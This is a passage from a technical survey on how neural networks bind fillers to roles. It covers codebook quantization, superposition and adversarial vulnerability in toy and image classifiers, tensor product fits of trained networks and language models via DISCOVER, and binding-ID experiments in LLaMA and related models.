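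A codebook also discards graded similarity. If *dogs* and *wolves* share an entry, later layers cannot distinguish them. If they have separate entries, a later layer can still use any similarity between the two entry vectors, but the index numbers carry little or no meaning, since entry 17 need not resemble entry 18 any more than entry 900. A system that passes on only the index numbers must therefore learn about *dogs* and *wolves* separately, and it loses the transfer between similar fillers described earlier.

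Unused codebook entries waste capacity. A codebook of 128 entries can carry seven bits per symbol, but only five if the network uses just 32 of them. In Liu and colleagues' method, training moves only the entry that the network selects, so an entry that is never the nearest to any vector may never become useful. Liu and colleagues start the entries at the centres of clusters in the data, which makes it more likely that each has some vectors nearby. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic add a penalty when the network uses some entries much more than others.

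The best codebook size depends on the task. In the experiment with coloured shapes, cutting each message into eight segments gave 88% on two-object questions, compared with 80.5% for one segment and 84% for sixteen. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) reports better results when the network sets the number of codes and the codebook size itself.

### An attack through an overlapping feature

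In interpretability research, *superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions, which is narrower than the general sense of adding vectors together. Such features cannot all be orthogonal, and an attacker can exploit their overlap.

Suppose a classifier stores evidence for three classes in two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, −0.8) for C. It multiplies each direction by the evidence for that class and adds the results. To score a class, it takes the dot product of this sum with the class's direction. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence.

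An input with 0.4 of A, 0.5 of B and none of C gives the vector (0.4, 0.5). The scores are 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.16 for C, so the classifier correctly chooses B. Adding 0.1 of C changes the vector to (0.46, 0.42), and the classifier chooses A, even though the evidence for A and B has not changed and B still has the most. The attack works because C's direction overlaps positively with A's and negatively with B's. With three orthogonal directions, the added evidence would have changed only the score for C.

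An attacker can do better by changing all three inputs. Stevinson and colleagues proved that the most efficient change to each input is proportional to the dot product of its direction with the target's direction minus the original's. Here that difference is (1, −1), so the changes are in the proportions 1 for A, −1 for B and 1.4 for C. The largest change is to C, which is neither the original answer nor the target. A total change of just over 0.05 switches the answer to A, although the evidence is still stronger for B (about 0.47) than for A (about 0.43).

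*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported the connection between overlapping features and adversarial vulnerability, in a small network trained to reconstruct its input from fewer dimensions. As the network packed in more features, its vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. The paper left open whether this extends to real networks, since other explanations of adversarial inputs do not involve overlapping features.

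Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with small classifiers suggest that having fewer dimensions than classes makes a network more vulnerable to attack. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone cannot explain the whole fall, because accuracy was still 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned orthogonal directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In that case, any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

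Vulnerability depends on the direction of the overlap between features as well as its size. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that vulnerability dipped when a network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the readout of the other below zero, and the network's ReLU units then set it to zero. Opposite features are as far from orthogonal as two different directions can be, so some non-orthogonal arrangements can also limit this kind of attack.

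### Evidence from real classifiers

The photograph classifiers in the table above are a harder test of the idea. In the narrowest classifier, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack on one class would affect the others with a correlation of 0.89. In the widest, the correlation was 0.16. Overlap therefore helps determine the form an attack takes. But cutting the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%, even though accuracy on clean images rose by more than 30 points.

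Stevinson and colleagues take the flat scores as evidence that attacks do not succeed merely because a narrow network has less capacity. The scores also suggest that separating the class directions does not make a real classifier safe. One likely reason is that the experiment changed only the last layer, so an attacker could still exploit weaknesses in earlier ones. Stevinson and colleagues claim that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

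Gorton and Lewis instead tested how packing changes under *adversarial training*, which includes attacked inputs in the training set. In toy networks, it reduced the number of features per dimension. They could not measure packing directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity using a few features at a time. Its descriptions were more accurate for the adversarially trained classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less packing. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. However, they could not change the packing in a real network to test whether this affected its robustness.

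In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can increase the number of features a network represents. They used sparse autoencoders to count *effective features*, a measure that gives little weight to features with little activity. Adversarial training increased this number up to twofold on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Networks with more capacity tended to add features. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, early layers lost up to half of their features while late layers gained up to four times as many. The count depends on the quality of the autoencoder, but if it is roughly right, a network can become more robust while representing more features.

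Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that when packing decreases, it does so because the network stops representing features that an attacker can easily overwrite. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. The design made this outcome very likely, because the attacks were a tenth as long as an average input, or about 1.3 when a fifth of the features are active, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. The network became more robust by discarding information that the attacks could overwhelm, so the experiment does not show that the remaining features were safer because they overlapped less.

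### Attacks on bindings

These attack experiments all concern features or classes, and none varies the overlap between roles. The algebra, however, suggests how overlapping roles could help an attacker. If each role serves as its own key, anyone who can alter the object's vector can also change what the network decodes as the subject, through the intrusion described earlier.

Exact keys prevent changes to the object from affecting the subject, but they can amplify a direct alteration of the stored matrix just as they amplify random noise, by up to 25% in the earlier example. Orthogonal roles also prevent changes to the object from affecting the subject, and with them a direct alteration shifts the result by no more than its own size. In theory, orthogonal roles are therefore the safest choice against both attacks, although the choice of roles makes no difference if an attacker can change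 the subject's own vector.

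## Tensor product structure found inside trained networks

An ordinary network may learn vectors with tensor product structure without being designed to. A method called DISCOVER tests this by fitting an explicit tensor product representation to a network's vectors, then replacing the originals with the fitted vectors. If the network still gives the right answers, the fitted vectors contain the information that its later stages use. McCoy and colleagues introduced the method in a 2018 paper on recurrent networks and extended it to large language models in 2026.

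### How DISCOVER works

A recurrent network can be trained to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder condenses the list into one vector, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone. The vector must therefore record which letters are in the list and where each one is.

The researcher first chooses a *role scheme*, a hypothesis about which roles the network uses, such as position from the left. The next step is to train a linearly transformed tensor product representation,

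W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

to come as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each list. Training adjusts a vector for each letter, a vector for each role, the matrix W and the vector b, while the network itself stays fixed. Finally, the decoder receives the fitted vectors in place of the encoder's, and the researcher counts how often it still produces the whole list correctly.

The tensor product formula cannot fit every encoder, because it implies equations that an encoder with nonlinear units need not satisfy. For example, if roles are positions from the left, each letter in each position contributes a fixed vector, so the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ.

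The test is also more demanding than a linear readout, because DISCOVER has to reconstruct everything the decoder needs and not just one fact.

### Early results from recurrent networks

In the 2018 experiments, networks copied lists of up to six digits. For a network that read from left to right, the best roles were two-sided positions, which record a digit's place from both ends of the list. The decoder was right more than 99% of the time with these roles, compared with 87% for positions counted from the left and 11% for positions counted from the right. Only tree positions fitted a network that grouped the digits into a tree. None of the six role schemes fitted a network that read in both directions, but that network had learned the task less well, with 83% accuracy.

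The result depended strongly on the task. For a network that sorted digits into ascending order, a *bag-of-words* scheme, which gives every element the same role and so discards order, reached 89%, close to the best scheme's 92%. Sorting does not depend on the order of the input, and the network seems to have largely discarded that order.

McCoy and colleagues found similar results for four sentence encoders then in use. On three of the four tasks they tried, a bag of words reproduced the encoders' behaviour about as well as any structured scheme. On the fourth, judging whether one sentence follows from another, structured schemes reproduced some encoders' behaviour better. For one encoder that built trees, a scheme based on tree positions preserved 76% of a classifier's answers, compared with 58% for a bag of words. The researchers suspected that the encoders' training tasks had not depended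 much on sentence structure.

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, removed the need to choose the roles in advance. They added a small network that reads the input and learns, as part of the fit, to assign each word one of 50 roles. They applied it to a recurrent network that had learned SCAN commands with 98% accuracy. The fitted vectors gave the right output 94.83% of the time, compared with 44.00% for the best hand-made role scheme.

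Those assignments could blend several roles. Restricting each word to its strongest role cut accuracy to 82%, but refitting the other vectors to these single roles restored it to 92%. The network therefore had something close to a discrete set of roles, though not one the researchers had thought of.

### Letter sequences and their controls

The 2026 study began with three tasks on lists of one to six letters: copying, reversing and interleaving, which takes letters alternately from the start and end of the list. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of task and architecture, 120 in all, and fitted five role schemes to each network.

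| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | second | 6 |
| From the right | third from last | 6 |
| Two-sided | one letter before, two after | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

A standard transformer keeps a separate vector for each letter, so each vector may need to hold only one binding, which makes the test too easy. The study therefore included a *bottleneck* transformer, whose decoder can access only the vector at the first position. That vector has to hold the entire list, like the single vector in the recurrent and feedforward networks.

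Two-sided positions worked well for all 12 combinations of network type and task. Average accuracy was above 0.99 for 11 of them and 0.973 for the other, bottleneck transformers that reversed lists. A bag of words did badly on all three tasks. Positions from the left generally suited copying better and positions from the right suited reversing better, but neither was enough for most of the interleaving networks.

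The number of roles alone does not explain how well a scheme fits, even though more roles mean more parameters to adjust. The neighbour scheme has 729 roles but fit worse than the two-sided scheme in every case, and the two one-sided schemes often gave very different results although each has six roles.

The two-sided scheme's success does not establish exactly which roles the network uses, because the scheme can imitate either one-sided scheme by giving the same vector to every role that shares a position from the side that scheme counts from. A good fit shows that the chosen roles are sufficient to reproduce the network's behaviour, but the network may use fewer distinctions than the two-sided scheme allows.

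### The full stop as a summary of the sentence

Language models produce a vector for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at each layer, so it is less obvious where to look for the structure of a whole sentence. In these models, a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop, the first token whose vector can contain information about the whole sentence.

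They took vectors from five layers in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For each layer and type of text, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct the text before the full stop. The decoders reconstructed simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. Counting only word-for-word reconstructions as correct, accuracy was typically above 85% on lists of three to five nouns and above 50% on sentences with more varied grammar.

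The fitted vectors preserved this performance. They gave perfect reconstructions of the simple sentences when the roles were subject, verb and object. On lists, vectors fitted with two-sided positions as roles closely matched the originals, using only 12 roles. A scheme in which each word's role was the word before it did much worse, even with 301 roles.

For the more complex sentences, two-sided positions also work better than roles based on grammar. They still did when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence, so the full stop's vector seems to encode mainly word order.

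On these complex sentences, the decoders were more accurate with the fitted vectors than with the original ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96, although the decoder was never trained on fitted vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have tensor product structure plus noise. The decoder learned to rely on that structure, which the fitted vectors contain without the noise.

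The fitted vectors have an advantage in this comparison because DISCOVER builds each one from the correct list of words and positions, so it can restore a word that the model's own vector had lost. The rise is good evidence that the decoder learned a rule of this form, but it doesn't mean that 96% of the sentences could be recovered from the original vectors.

### Replacing the input vectors of GPT-OSS

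Because the decoders were new networks, their success does not establish that the language models themselves use this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 with its parameters open to the public, and let the model answer from the replacements. It had six tasks:

- working out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
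- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past tense to present
- turning statements into questions

They replaced the vectors at all 25 layers for every input token that could differ between examples, but not for the fixed instructions. The same role scheme worked best for all six tasks. Under this scheme, each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones, and each role combines two positions in the structure of the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for *poet* contains *spy* in a role that combines *spy*'s position as subject noun with *poet*'s position as object noun.

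With this scheme, GPT-OSS performed almost as well as it did with its own vectors. The largest gap in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector contained only its own token performed worse, so the model appears to store several bindings in one vector.

The successful scheme often had the most roles. For the Python task it had 3,771, compared with 1,329 for two-sided positions. For the logical premises it had fewer, 1,772 compared with 1,956, but still fitted better.

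The arithmetic result also suggests that GPT-OSS can do much of the multiplication after reading the expression, as it writes the answer. Each fitted vector is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens, with no term that depends jointly on two numbers, but the model still got nearly all the answers right.

### Editing one binding

If a sentence's vector is a sum of bindings, subtracting one binding and adding another should change only one part of the sentence. Soulos and colleagues introduced this test, now called *constituent surgery*.

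In the earlier example, "cats chase dogs" without its verb had the matrix [[1, 3], [2, −1]]. Suppose a network stores the sum and the difference of the two numbers in each row, so its vector for the sentence is (4, −2, 1, 3). The same transformation turns dogs-as-object, [[0, 3], [0, −1]], into (3, −3, −1, 1). If *birds* is (2, 2), birds-as-object becomes (2, −2, 2, −2). The edit is:

(4, −2, 1, 3) − (3, −3, −1, 1) + (2, −2, 2, −2) = (3, −1, 4, 0)

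This is exactly the vector for "cats chase birds". Changing one word changed all four numbers, so nobody could have made this edit by finding a single unit that stores the object.

In a trained network, the edit starts with a vector from the network and uses two bindings from the fit. These edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks. McCoy and colleagues then tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. The model gave the intended answer an average of 90.3% of the time. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34, worked 97.8% of the time.

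They also edited roles. Subtracting *polite* as a modifier of the object and adding it as a modifier of the subject should make the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to change the tense, moving an adjective this way succeeded 98.0% of the time and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2% of the time.

Each edit also had to change the vectors of later tokens, since the scheme assumes that those vectors contain the word too. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own vector, replacing a filler still worked nearly as well, but changing a role worked much less often. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and information about structure across the vectors of many tokens.

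An edit that moves an adjective might change only its place in the word order. To test this, McCoy and colleagues paired edits that moved an adjective between the same two places in the word order but between different grammatical positions, and applied each edit to the other sentence's vectors. If only word order mattered, the swapped edits should have worked as well as the matching ones.

Matching edits succeeded 94–100% of the time. Swapped edits succeeded at most 7% of the time in sentences with prepositional phrases, but up to 61% in sentences with relative clauses. GPT-OSS's roles are therefore mostly grammatical but depend partly on word order.

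### Bindings withheld from the fit

A good fit does not rule out a conjunctive code. In the purely local case described earlier, the tensor product has a separate cell for every possible binding, so W can map each binding to any vector, unrelated to the others, even though the formula still has the form of a tensor product.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial encoders whose structure they knew. One was a true tensor product representation, and the other summed unrelated random vectors, one for each letter-position pair. DISCOVER imitated both accurately when every pair had appeared during fitting.

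To tell the two kinds of code apart, they withheld some letter-position pairs from the fit, such as A in first position, C in third and D in fourth, though all these letters appeared in other positions. If the network combines letters and positions by a general rule, the fit can learn the vectors for A and for first position separately, then predict their binding. If each pair has an unrelated vector, the fit cannot predict the withheld pairs. On this test, DISCOVER succeeded with the artificial tensor product and failed completely with the unrelated vectors.

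McCoy and colleagues compared the results with a demanding baseline. If the pairs for A, C and D in the list A M C D Q W were withheld from the fit, a method with no general rule for binding could at best place M, Q and W correctly and fill the three gaps with A, C and D in random order, which would be right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!. It is 100% for one pair, so that case can't show a general rule for binding, and it falls to 50% for two, 17% for three and 4% for four.

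Almost every network beat the baseline when the lists or sentences contained several withheld pairs. The standard transformers that interleaved letters did not, nor did GPT-OSS doing arithmetic or vectors from the first layer of some language models. Results for several of the letter networks varied widely between runs.

The successes often depended on an extra penalty that discouraged DISCOVER from using more dimensions than it needed. For full-stop vectors from three of the models, accuracy on examples with five withheld pairs was zero without the penalty and 86–90% with it. McCoy and colleagues used these examples to choose the penalty's strength and tested on other withheld pairs. The baseline for five pairs is below 1%, so the penalty is unlikely to have produced such scores unless the vectors had systematic structure.

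They withheld the pairs only from the fit, not from the network's training. GPT-OSS had been trained on enormous amounts of text in which the nouns appeared as both subjects and objects. The test therefore concerns how a network represents bindings it has already learned, and a network could pass it and still fail on a binding absent from its training data.

### Probes and analogies as consequences

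If a network's vectors are tensor product representations, several common methods for studying networks should work on them. Zhang and McCoy derived four of these methods from the tensor product formula and built working versions from the fitted vectors.

The simplest test is the additive analogy. In a tensor product representation, subtracting the vector for "cats chase dogs" from the vector for "cats chase mice" and adding the vector for "birds chase dogs" gives the vector for "birds chase mice", because cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object cancel. In recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists, analogies of this kind identified the right list 99.2% of the time.

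A linear readout of the subject approximately reverses W to recover the matrix, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with each known filler. Each step is linear, so the three combine into one set of weights that needs no training of its own. On sentence vectors from EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns text into vectors, readouts built this way were as accurate as trained ones, at close to 100%. On vectors from ModernBERT, another such model, the subject readout was 90% accurate, compared with 99% for a trained one.

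Zhang and McCoy also built sparse autoencoders with one feature for each binding, and these reproduced 96% of the variance in the sentence vectors on average. The fourth method, activation patching, copies a vector from a model's run on one sentence into its run on another to see how the output changes. When they computed the replacement vector from the fitted bindings instead of running the model on the other sentence, the effects were almost identical, with correlations of 0.9998 or higher in three language models.

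The researchers take the agreement between the methods as a sign that they all detect the same structure. But the analogies would also work with a conjunctive code, because the cancellation requires only that each binding contribute a fixed vector, and those vectors could be entirely unrelated.

Their own test with withheld pairs addresses this point. In the list networks, 94% of outputs were still correct on lists with at least one withheld pair. The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the baseline for a list with just one such pair is already 100% by McCoy and colleagues' standard.

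### Why a good fit does not reveal orthogonal roles

DISCOVER cannot show whether a network's roles are orthogonal. Suppose a network stores the matrix for "cats chase dogs" that came from the overlapping roles (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which was [[2.8, 2.4], [1.4, −0.8]]. DISCOVER can reproduce this matrix with those roles and a W that changes nothing. It can also get the same matrix from the orthogonal roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give [[1, 3], [2, −1]], with a W that replaces each row (x, y) with (x + 0.6y, 0.8y). The two versions also agree on every other sentence, so no test of the fitted vectors could distinguish them.

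The same holds for any invertible matrix A. If we replace every role r with Ar and change W so that it first undoes A, all the fitted vectors stay the same. When the fitted roles are linearly independent, we can choose A to make them orthogonal or nearly parallel. We therefore can't infer anything about the network from the dot products between fitted role vectors. A penalty on unused dimensions may favour some roles over others, but this is an effect of the fitting procedure.

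McCoy and colleagues included W because a network could have the same structure as a tensor product in a rotated or stretched form. Including W also means that the fit cannot identify the binding operation, since a network that used Plate's, Gayler's or Kanerva's compressed scheme would pass the test too. McCoy and colleagues accept this because their claim is about binding by multiplication and combining by addition, which these schemes share.

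Testing whether roles are orthogonal requires measuring angles in the network's own vectors. One can replace *cats* with *dogs* as the subject, record how the vector changes, do the same for the object, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two changes. In the example above, the changes are (2, −3) ⊗ (1, 0) and (2, −3) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8), and their cosine is 0.6 regardless of the fit DISCOVER found. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh compared changes in different concepts in much this way in their measurements of image encoders, described earlier.

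A low cosine would indicate orthogonal roles only in a network that also passed the test with withheld pairs. Unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space of many dimensions, so a conjunctive code would also give a cosine close to zero. Language models also tend to have a few dimensions with very large values, which can dominate a cosine. McCoy and colleagues rescaled every dimension to the same spread before fitting, which changes the angles. Changing the object and measuring how far a readout of the subject moves would be a useful check, since this measures interference directly.

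Zhang and McCoy found that replacing one subject with another in ModernBERT changed the vector in nearly the same direction whatever the rest of the sentence was (average cosine similarity 0.89). They did not compare changes to subjects with changes to objects.

Another result suggests that some networks do not separate roles cleanly. A gated recurrent network learned to reverse lists of six tokens perfectly, and the fitted vectors preserved that behaviour almost completely. Yet a trained linear readout identified the last token 100% of the time and the first only 59%. If all six roles had been orthogonal and equally strong, every position should have been easy to read. The readouts had only five passes through the training data, which may account for part of the difference.

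### Compositional codes that fail on new bindings

These findings seem hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which networks fail on new bindings, such as *hedgehog* as an object in COGS. McCoy and colleagues explain the apparent conflict with the idea that a network may develop compositional vectors only for the filler-role pairs in its training data.

On this account, the encoder would place the vectors for hedgehog-as-subject, cat-as-object and dog-as-object correctly in a regular arrangement. It would not do this for hedgehog-as-object, because no training example had required it to. A researcher who examined only bindings seen in training would therefore find a perfect tensor product.

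McCoy and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but have not tested it. Their example, word2vec, is a look-up table in which each word's vector can take any value. An encoder uses the same weights for every sentence, so there is some reason to expect it to treat a new binding like the familiar ones. The failure could also come from the network's later stages rather than its encoder.

DISCOVER could separate these explanations if researchers withheld the same pairs from the network's training and from the fit. The fit would then predict a vector for hedgehog-as-object from the vectors for "hedgehog" and the object role. If the decoder gave the right answer with the predicted vector but not with the encoder's own, the problem would be in the encoder. If the decoder failed with both vectors, the later stages would be the more likely cause.

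### Between eliminating symbols and implementing them

McCoy and colleagues also use their results to revisit the dispute that began with Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Eliminativists* hold that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of thought, except perhaps as a rough description. *Implementationalists* hold that a network can match the abilities of a symbol system only by implementing one.

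The experiments count against the eliminative view, at least for these tasks. Networks without built-in symbols learned vectors that behave like symbolic structures, and editing one constituent usually changed the output as a symbolic account would predict. An eliminativist could reply that the symbols were already in the training data, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that such structure may emerge only when symbol-using systems, such as people, produced the data.

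McCoy and colleagues nevertheless reject the implementational view in favour of *limitivism*, a middle position that Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, such as unlimited training or size, but in practice realise them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues cite the average success rate of 90.3% for edits in GPT-OSS, since a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time. They put more weight on the rise from 0.71 to 0.96 in decoding, because it suggests that the exact structure is an idealised version of what the model's vectors contain.

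The first argument is weak. The researchers chose the roles and estimated the vectors, so an edit could fail because their description of an exact symbol system was slightly wrong. The second argument is better, because the decoder learned only from the model's own vectors and still worked best with the exact structure. Even so, an implementationalist could call the deviations hardware noise, which doesn't stop an ordinary computer from counting as a symbol system.

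The dispute then depends on whether the deviations do anything useful. McCoy and colleagues think the deviations may help networks combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of natural language. If so, replacing a model's vectors with exact tensor product representations should make it worse at tasks that depend on those patterns. Their tasks cannot test this, because a short symbolic program could solve each perfectly.

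## How language models tie attributes to entities

A language model keeps a separate vector for every token it has read and can access all of them later, so it does not have to pack a whole text into one vector. In a text where Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand, the model can leave each fact where the words occur and look up the right one when asked about Bob. It still needs some record that *Thailand* goes with *Bob* and not with *Alice*. Much of the evidence suggests that the model gives matching tags to words that belong together.

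### Swapping the tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call such a tag a *binding ID*. They propose that the model adds one vector to the person and another to the country, and that both depend only on k, the number of the pair:

person's vector = f(person) + p(k)

country's vector = g(country) + c(k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag has the same number as Bob's.

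Most of their tests used LLaMA-30b and texts with two pairs. They first replaced the vectors at "France" with the vectors at the country name in the same position in another text. The model then answered as if the original text had named the new country, so the information it needs about the country is stored at that word.

The next experiment changed the apparent positions of the words. LLaMA encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention layers, and an experimenter can alter the rotation without altering the rest of the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping the countries had a small effect, but only because the model was slightly biased towards whichever country came later. The model was therefore not matching people to countries by their apparent positions.

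In a more precise test, Feng and Steinhardt changed only the tags. They subtracted the first country's vector from the second's and averaged the result over 500 texts. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves c(2) − c(1). Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer stated in the text, after a correction for its general preference for some answers.

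| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same edit to both, with random vectors of equal length | 97% | 100% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them, so the edits were not simply damaging the model. When Feng and Steinhardt used three pairs and shifted every tag by one place, the answers shifted to match on most tasks, more reliably in the larger LLaMA and Pythia models.

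The model also reuses the same tags for different kinds of fact, as a compositional code should. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in three-pair texts about capitals. Accuracy was 88% with tags estimated from the capitals task itself, 80% with tags from sentences about food and 71% with tags from sentences about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing.

Language models do not always use tags to tie attributes to entities. In a multiple-choice task, the model Tulu-13b read options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" before a film review. Copying the vectors at the end of the word "Negative" from a text with the letters exchanged into the original text was almost enough to change which letter the model gave. A tag-based account would not predict this, because the word and its place in the list were the same in both texts. The vectors at the end of the option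 seem to have encoded the letter and the option together.

### Adding a tag and multiplying by a role

Additive tags, unlike tensor products, cannot record which item has which tag once the tagged vectors are summed into one. Take *cats* as (1, 2) and *dogs* as (3, −1), as before, and let the tags be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Cats with the first tag is (2, 2) and dogs with the second is (3, 0), which add up to (5, 2). If we exchange the tags, the vectors become (1, 3) and (4, −1), which also add up to (5, 2). The corresponding sums of tensor products are [[1, 3], [2, −1]] and [[3, 1], [−1, 2]], which differ.

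Additive tags work in a transformer because (2, 2) and (3, 0) stay at different tokens. The tokens act as slots, and the tags indicate which slots belong together. Multiplication happens later, when attention compares the tag in the question with the tags in the text. Without its exponential, attention would work like the outer-product memory described earlier, with tags as roles and attributes as fillers, so overlap between tags would cause interference just as overlap between roles does.

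The exponential in standard attention removes much of this interference unless the tags nearly coincide. Suppose there are two tags of length 1 and attention multiplies each dot product by ten before applying the exponential. If the tags have a dot product of 0.6, the right attribute gets 98% of the weight, but at 0.95 it gets only 62%.

Other transformers do put many bindings into one vector. OthelloGPT is a small model that learned to predict legal moves from the records of 20 million Othello games. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a probe that treats the 64 squares as roles and their states (own piece, opponent's piece or empty) as fillers. The probe read the squares' states from a single vector of 512 numbers with 99% accuracy. Its role vectors needed only 52 numbers each, too few for 64 roles to be orthogonal or even linearly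 independent. This size is enough when the readout only has to choose between three states.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B does not consistently encode the contents of all seven boxes in a story in the final token's vector. This does not conflict with *Tensor Product Representation Probes* or the full-stop experiments with DISCOVER. Gathering the whole board in one place is useful for OthelloGPT because the legality of a move can depend on many squares at once, whereas answering a question about one person requires only one fact.

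### Nearby tags

Feng and Steinhardt also tested which vectors can serve as tags. They gave LLaMA-13b texts containing two entity-attribute pairs and erased the difference between the pairs' tags, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance. They then fixed one pair's tag and varied the other's within a plane built from three of the model's own tags.

Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two tags were close together but was consistently high when they were far enough apart, even for mixtures of tags well outside the region between the original three. Valid tags therefore form a continuous space rather than a fixed list, although a vector in a random direction does not work as a tag.

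This experiment comes closer to a direct test of overlap than any of those with built-in tensor products, because it changed only the separation between two tags in a trained network. Separation clearly affected retrieval, but the model did well whenever the tags were far enough apart, so the result doesn't show that orthogonal tags have a special advantage.

### Tags that follow the order of mention

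If tags are points in a continuous space, they may have a meaningful arrangement. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for one in Llama2-7B, using texts that paired seven objects with the boxes that held them, as in "The coffee is in Box Z". They collected the model's vectors for the box named in each question and found the directions in which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes lay along one direction in the order the text mentioned them. The pattern also appeared in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

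Moving a box's vector along that direction changed what the model said was inside it. In one text, Box Z contained the coffee, and the other boxes contained a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat, in that order. One step changed the answer from the coffee to the stone, and two steps changed it to the map. The third step gave the map again and the fourth gave the string, so no step produced the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, and steps of a fixed size can land twice in one range or skip another. Across the whole dataset, three steps most often produced the attribute three places further on.

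In the editing experiment, moving along a single direction shifted the model's answers through the list roughly in order. This is hard to reconcile with orthogonal tags, because no straight line passes close to each of seven orthogonal vectors of equal length in turn.

The same researchers later studied texts that state several facts about each person, such as where someone was born and where they live now (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*). They found that each attribute's vector in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B encodes two numbers, one for the entity the attribute belongs to and one for the relation that connects them. Plotted against each other, the two numbers form a grid. A linear readout predicted them with an R² of about 0.95 in 13 arrangements, including some with three entities and four relations. On sentences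 about two people, such as a nurse and a CEO, the method identified the right person 95% of the time when the facts matched a stereotype and 94% when they contradicted it.

A high R² alone does not show that the tags lie on a line, because a readout could recover the order of seven orthogonal tags perfectly by giving them weights from one to seven. The interventions are better evidence. When Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's vector across the grid in Llama3-8B-Instruct, the model's score for that attribute was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Shifts of the same size in a random plane made little difference.

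Similar relations also had similar codes. The tags for jobs that a person "works as" and "serves as" lay close together, as did those for jobs that the person "hates" and "dislikes", in a different region. A system with orthogonal roles would have kept all four relations apart. The overlap might let the model treat related facts alike, but Dai and colleagues did not test whether it helps with relations new to the model.

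### Twenty entities and three ways to find them

Order-based tags work well for two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on up to 20 groups of entities.

Their method compares two texts. The first is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Just before the model retrieves its answer to the second question, the experimenters copy the vector of the last token into the run on the first text. The model's new answer reveals what the vector contained:

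- *Jam* means that it contained a position. Ann came second in the second text, and jam comes second in the first.
- *Ale* means that it contained the name Ann, which the model then looked up in the first text. This is the *lexical* mechanism.
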